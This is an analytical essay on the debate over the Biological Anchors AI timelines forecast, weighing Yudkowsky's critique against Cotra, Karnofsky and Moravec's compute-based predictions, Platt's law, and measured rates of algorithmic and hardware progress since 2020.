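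One commenter on Karnofsky's reply noted that Cotra had assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. So her model allows for Yudkowsky's objection, although he would presumably give it far more weight.

Another commenter worried more about data. Language models can learn from the huge amount of text people have already written, but there may be no comparable data for other abilities. The reply was that a company spending $10 billion on compute could spend $1 billion on 2,000 professionals to create the data, paying each $100,000 a year for five years. The commenter wasn't convinced, because data that captures how to do a very hard task may itself be very hard to make. If so, the compute could be affordable for years before anyone knew how to use it, and the bound would fail.

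### What evolution's bill can show

Part of Bio Anchors doesn't depend on the GPT design at all. Cotra also estimated how much computation evolution used to produce human brains. *Biological Anchors* gives the calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals alive at a time × 10^5 operations per second each = 10^41 operations

One commenter on Karnofsky's reply, interpreting Yudkowsky, argued that we can learn very little about AI research from this figure. Evolution and human researchers search the space of possible designs very differently, and researchers can have insights, so anyone who uses the compute needed for one search to predict the other must show that the two are connected. The commenter accepted that the compute needed to simulate evolution in enough detail would be an upper bound. But nobody knows how much detail is enough, and the commenter thought the number was too large to be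 relevant to timelines.

Karnofsky answered that evolution is only a minor part of Bio Anchors, used mainly as an upper bound. But the evolution anchor alone implies a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He didn't think that pointing out the differences between evolution and AI development refutes a guess that AI will need no more compute than evolution did.

Karnofsky is right that an upper bound holds as long as researchers do no worse than blind search, even if they don't work like evolution. The commenter still has a point about usefulness, because the bound that is hardest to dispute is also the loosest. Karnofsky expects a project to be able to afford that much computation by 2100, which doesn't help much in choosing between 2030 and 2060. The tighter bounds require assuming that researchers can train something like a brain-sized neural network, and Yudkowsky rejects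 that assumption.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also compares Bio Anchors with Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that thirty years just sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters will produce that figure. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge mentioned Platt's law in a 1993 speech, and in its abstract he predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge was making fun of himself, since Vinge also gave a more careful range of 2005 to 2030.

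*Biological Anchors* illustrates how easily parameters can produce a date. In its example, a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and he takes the moon to be 350,000 metres across (a tenth of its real size), so ships need to double in length 10.8 times. At 18 years per doubling, space travel begins in 2052. With the 15-year doubling time that his data first suggested, it would begin in 2020.

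Cotra's inputs were also unsettled. When she shared the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numerical estimates as "very much in flux". But when *Biological Anchors* changed several of them at once, including the weights on the anchors, the share of national income a project could spend, and the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The small shift is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because some of the changes pushed the date earlier while others pushed it later.

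Platt's law fits actual forecasts reasonably well as an average, since the 65 predictions in the AI Impacts collection have a median of 30 years. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, plotted these data and thought the law held up well enough for a joke. Karnofsky disagreed, so Barnett fitted a regression line, which ran later than Platt's and implied that Bio Anchors should have given a date more than thirty years away. A few very distant forecasts strongly affected the line. When Barnett removed every forecast beyond 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, the law looked better and the median forecast was 25 years.

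It does much worse as a rule about individual forecasts. Moravec put AI about ten years away in 1974 and forty years away in 1988. Karnofsky's median was also forty years, and he knew several people who estimated fifteen or less after reading Cotra's report.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had already studied an earlier version of the same collection, with 95 predictions. The most common forecast was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, a range that contained 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread out much like the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of adding anything. They were especially critical of arguments that go straight from Moore's law to AI, which they thought valid only if the forecaster had shown that AI needs no new insights, as Moravec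 had not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites their work as a reason for caution about any particular timeline.

AI Impacts found a problem with the comparison to failed predictions. The forecasts that have failed by any given date are mostly old ones with short horizons, because the longer ones haven't come due. If the failed forecasts still resemble the whole collection, recent forecasters must be predicting differently from earlier ones, so the resemblance doesn't show that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

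A constant horizon wouldn't necessarily be irrational, either. Someone who thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year will always put its median arrival about thirty years away. But this reasoning doesn't apply to people who forecast from compute. They think AI becomes more likely as hardware gets closer to some threshold, so their horizon should shrink by about a year each year. If their method kept giving a horizon of thirty years, it would be flawed.

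The obvious way to test Bio Anchors is to run it from an earlier year. Platt's law predicts that a forecaster in 1990 would have got 2020, but a sound method should have given a date close to 2050. Yudkowsky has his OpenPhil character say that the report tries to show that its method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too, but Karnofsky doesn't repeat the claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view that nobody in 1990 had enough information to run the method sensibly.

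Surveys give a better idea of whether forecasters respond to events. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), most survey results fell between 2035 and 2050, but from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070. Then, in October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. This was 13 years earlier than in the team's 2022 survey and cut the wait from 38 years to 24, a change that Platt's law doesn't explain.

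Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky should have said only that "a few decades" is a suspiciously familiar answer. He replies to this milder criticism that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades, if AI arrives when he or Yudkowsky expects. For forecasts as old as Moravec's, this is true mainly if Yudkowsky's dates are right. Someone who predicted in 1988 that AI would arrive in thirty years would be 12 years early if it came in 2030, but 42 years early if it came in 2060.

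### Why start with compute?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, wrote the most upvoted comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that AI progress depends on compute, research labour and time, and that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while labour has grown by only a few. He thought forecasters should use all three, but that it made sense to put the most work into compute because it had changed the most. Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good" given how hard the problem is. He accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and that Moravec hadn't foreseen the slowdown in hardware progress. But he said the AI boom was using huge amounts of compute, and had begun at around the amount Moravec's reasoning would predict.

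Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, because even a fixed number of researchers keeps adding to what the field knows. Shulman agreed that you can't tell from the growth trends alone how much each input contributed. He relied instead on experiments such as Christiano's chess comparison, and on sudden changes such as the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computing, which he thought tended to show that hardware contributed more. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program needs exponential growth in compute to make steady gains in playing strength. If other abilities work the same way, the enormous growth in compute doesn't by itself show that compute caused most of the progress.

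Shulman makes a good case for modelling compute carefully, but a weaker one for any particular date, because he doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main complaint that nobody knows how much compute AGI will need.

### Who has to prove what

Christiano thought past forecasts resembling Bio Anchors had done well compared with the alternatives, though he said evidence about other methods could easily change his mind. Neither he nor Yudkowsky provided a systematic comparison. Michie's survey is about the closest thing to a rival forecast with a track record, and it did roughly as well as Moravec's forecast. That is a reason not to dismiss compute-based forecasts, but it doesn't show that using compute made them more accurate.

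Karnofsky makes a weaker claim, that a resemblance to Moravec's forecast doesn't count against Bio Anchors. He explicitly says that this doesn't make Bio Anchors correct. He wants Bio Anchors to shift the views of people who start out thinking that AI is nowhere close. He doesn't think it gives people who already expect AI soon for other reasons an argument for changing their minds.

A commenter added that the burden of proof probably reverses when people have to decide what to do. People who think AI is more than a generation away find it easy to put off preparing and will be in trouble if they are wrong, whereas preparing too early still leaves people in a better position when AI arrives. Karnofsky agreed. Although his median forecast was forty years away, he said he often acted as though he had only ten to fifteen, partly because he thought his work would make the most difference if AI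 came that soon.

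## What a fair historical test shows

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both argue from Moravec's record, but neither said in advance what would count as success for a compute-based forecast. Anyone who wants to hindcast the method has to settle several things before looking at the results:

- Use only the information people had on the chosen date. Someone who feeds modern training costs into a forecast for 1988 is borrowing discoveries that nobody had made.
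- Keep the parameters and weights of that date too. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra gave real probability to compute requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 operations, so a tester who reweighted her anchors afterwards could get almost any date.
- Fix the event and the scoring rule. Otherwise Moravec's defenders can count a fast supercomputer as a hit while his critics count the same machine as a miss.
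- Name a rival method and score it in the same way. A miss of twenty years is only good or bad compared with how far off other forecasters were.
- Count the independent outcomes. A price trend that holds for thirty years supplies thirty data points, but they may amount to one success.

AGI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can directly test a forecast of when it will. Historical tests have to rely on substitutes, such as hardware milestones, narrower tasks that machines have mastered, and the growth rates that forecasters assumed. None of these tests the assumption that a given amount of compute is enough for AGI.

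### Moravec's hardware forecast

In 1988, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010. Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, which is several years too late. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

Moravec was right about both the date and the price, and if anything too cautious. A machine that arrives six years early at 60% of the predicted price delivers 13 to 27 times the expected performance per dollar, depending on whether that figure doubles every 24 or every 18 months. But Virginia Tech's machine set a record for low cost, so the typical gap was smaller.

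The $1,000 computer that Moravec expected by 2030 also came early. Graphics cards at about that price passed 10^13 operations a second around 2017. They passed 10^14, his later figure for the brain, around 2020, if we count the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. These are peak speeds on work that suits the chips. Moravec rated computers by benchmarks of more ordinary programs, so a strict comparison would give later dates.

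Others made more pessimistic forecasts than Moravec. He recalled that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s wrote that chips were close to their limits, and that magazines and newspapers in 1996 worried that progress might end within a decade. The engineers were wrong, and the journalists were partly right. The speed of single processors leveled off in the mid-2000s, but chips that do many calculations in parallel kept the price of computing falling.

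Extending the trend didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. According to Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10^16 operations a second, his estimate for the brain, in 2023. Computers at that price were still roughly a hundred times too slow that year. Moravec had far more room for error because his estimate for the brain was lower.

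None of this tests Moravec's AI forecast, because in 1988 he predicted human equivalence for 2028, which is still to come. The supercomputers of the early 2000s are evidence only against a view he had already dropped, that AI would arrive as soon as the necessary hardware existed, whatever its price.

### His check on past tasks

Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from what programs could do on computers of different speeds. At 1 MIPS, robot vision programs could track a white line. At 10 MIPS they could follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Good programs for reading print appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II used about 115 MIPS to recognise several thousand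 words from any English speaker.

Hanson objected in 1998 that these were fields many AI researchers had avoided *because* they needed so much processing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and a faster computer wouldn't necessarily help with that. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a huge store of knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec then accepted that hardware might not limit how fast that knowledge could be acquired. Moravec granted only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers suddenly getting 100 trillion operations a second.

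Hanson was right to criticize Moravec's test. Moravec picked his examples after seeing which programs worked, but a fair sample would have included the fields where faster computers had not helped. His examples also weren't very independent, since most were kinds of pattern recognition running on the same improving hardware. Later events have given more support to Moravec's view that AI needed faster hardware. Language models acquire their knowledge by training on vast amounts of text, which takes a great deal of compute. But they also required the text itself and new algorithms, so hardware wasn't all that researchers had been missing.

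Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is a clear event with a date, but it is a weak test of Moravec's method because he decided only after the match that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If he had predicted the win from his figure for the whole brain, he would have expected it about five doublings of computing power, or five to ten years, too late. Because he chose the fraction afterwards, he could have explained a win in almost any year.

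It is also unclear how powerful Deep Blue was. Moravec credited it with 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the 1998 paper, guessed that reprogrammable chips could give a desktop machine the same power, for chess and other tasks, for less than $6,000. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming, but the programming took longer than that suggests.

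Something Moravec predicted in advance would make a better substitute. He told Hanson that robots would have to evolve from the bottom up, in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. His 1991 schedule followed that order, with reptile-level robots arriving decades before reasoning machines. He got the order wrong, because language models were writing software and solving written reasoning problems before anyone sold a robot that could do general housework. This is a clear failure of his account of how AI would develop, even if his date turns out to be about right.

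### Bio Anchors since 2020

Cotra wrote down her growth rates in 2020, so data from the years since can test them without anyone having to guess what a careful person would have assumed. The quantity to check is effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

Cotra's numbers implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten compared this with measurements by the research group Epoch AI and found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Physical compute alone happened to grow 3.6-fold. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her biggest error was assuming that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, when they improved about 3-fold. She also made a smaller error by not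 accounting for longer training runs.

To see how much this matters, suppose that AI developers in 2020 were twelve orders of magnitude short of what they needed:

years to wait = 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Growth rates | Effective compute, per year | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All as forecast | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute as measured, algorithms as forecast | 4.7× | 18 |
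| Physical compute as forecast, algorithms as measured | 8.3× | 13 |
| All as measured | 10.7× | 12 |

This is only an illustration, since steady 3.6-fold growth would have given 2042, whereas Cotra's median was 2052. But correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the excess.

Most of her error came from the evidence she had. Her main source, the study of image-recognition models, found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed slower progress because she thought researchers would find it easier to optimise a narrow benchmark than a transformative system. That adjustment explains only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and her source had measured an easy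 one. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model.

Newer estimates mostly make the error look larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, or gains of 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the yearly gain at about sixfold, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, guessed 6.3-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Developers can match that performance partly by training on a stronger model's output. A commenter on that essay thought 60-fold was too high for catching up and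 3-fold too low.

Lifland also quotes Anson Ho, the first author of an Epoch AI paper on the subject, who informally judged that most of the progress of the previous two years came from better algorithms rather than more training compute. That fits Yudkowsky's complaint that knowledge is hard to forecast. But progress has been steady enough to extrapolate for at least a few years. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) graded a 2024 forecast of roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute as on track in mid-2026.

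There is much less evidence about how much compute transformative AI needs. Cotra's anchors differ partly in the length of the tasks the AI must learn, from seconds to years. By early 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was making progress on those that take hours. Astral Codex Ten concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. It also argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, because keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, people should distrust the ones in the middle too. Choosing the most plausible anchor in 2026 also breaks the rule about keeping the old weights.

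### Why the corrected date is not a successful hindcast

Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 once it has the measured growth rates, and that this matches current expectations. The original calculation needed more than that. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, used a model that Tom Davidson had built for Open Philanthropy in 2023, which extends Bio Anchors by letting AI speed up its own development. Davidson's version predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox made two changes:

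- With the new growth rates alone, the date moved to late 2034.
- With a lower compute requirement alone, it moved to 2032.
- With both, it moved to late 2028.

He then allowed for growth to slow as budgets ran into limits, and ended up with an average of 2030 across his scenarios.

The lower requirement came from a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. Using Davidson's curve, Crox inferred that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. Yudkowsky had said nobody knew this number, and Crox cut it by a factor of 5,000. Crox himself calls this change the more debatable one. The change also replaces much of the biology with an observation of what current AI can do.

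This is a refit, meaning Crox reran an old model with parameters measured later. A refit can help show which inputs were wrong, but it can't show how the method would have performed in 2020, when nobody had the measurements from 2020 to 2025 or had seen the AI of 2024. A hindcast also has to be compared with something that happened. Matching what people expect in 2026 shows only agreement with their opinions, and they have seen the same measurements.

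The critique of Cotra's draft that gave the range of 10^24 to 10^50 shows how differently a well-informed person might have corrected the model at the time. The critic objected, with good reason, that Cotra had used single values for prices, algorithms and spending, so her final probabilities left out much of the uncertainty. But he also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic, and saw about an 80% chance that its milestones would come later than she said. Cotra had assumed that performance per dollar would improve by about 32% a year, while he expected 19% to 26% at best. The measured rate, in Crox's figures, was 35% to 60%, so his correction would have made the forecast later and worse. One commenter made the more useful point that extra uncertainty should also raise the chance of AI by 2030.

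### What both sides said in 2021

Yudkowsky thought the date Bio Anchors gave for AI was too late, and opinion has since shifted toward earlier dates. By 2022, Cotra herself had moved her median forecast forward to 2040. But Yudkowsky gave no median, so nobody can say how close he was.

People disagree about whether the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has come. Astral Codex Ten finds one relevant break in the trends since 2020, the arrival in about 2024 of test-time compute (letting a model reason for longer before it answers), but judges it too small to count. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls it exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so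 it can't replace much training.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a more usable criterion. He wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it halved the compute needed in less than two years. The compute needed has halved every six to eight months, so he was right about that, although the gain came from many improvements rather than one. His example was mixture-of-experts, a way of building a network from smaller specialised parts, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* lists it among the improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million, on more powerful chips.

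He guessed that the exact GPT design would level off near GPT-4. As far as outsiders know, nobody has trained a model of the size he had in mind, 3 × 10^14 parameters, so the guess remains untested at that size. But anyone who relied on it in 2021 to predict the language models of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

Karnofsky did better here. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he thought it was a mistake to confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, and deep learning still dominates. His median of about 2060 now looks late to most people in the debate, though he also gave at least a 10% chance by 2036.

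*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* declares Yudkowsky the winner, which is premature. Suppose his half-serious bet means a 50% chance of AI by about 2030, and Bio Anchors gives 10%. (The two define the event slightly differently.) The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Yudkowsky scores 0.25 whether or not AI arrives in time, while Bio Anchors scores 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't. Bio Anchors therefore has the better expected score if the true chance is below 30%.

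Forecasters who expect AI soon have at least begun to offer the near-term predictions that Yudkowsky asked for. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* rates the forecasters' description of coding agents working more like employees as fairly accurate. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, though, and being right about 2025 doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

Under current forecasts, either side could still prove right. Crox's central scenario puts full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Astral Codex Ten associates dates beyond the 2040s with people who expect deep learning to prove a dead end. If those people are right and transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's original median will have been off by only two years, making it a better forecast than the corrected model's.
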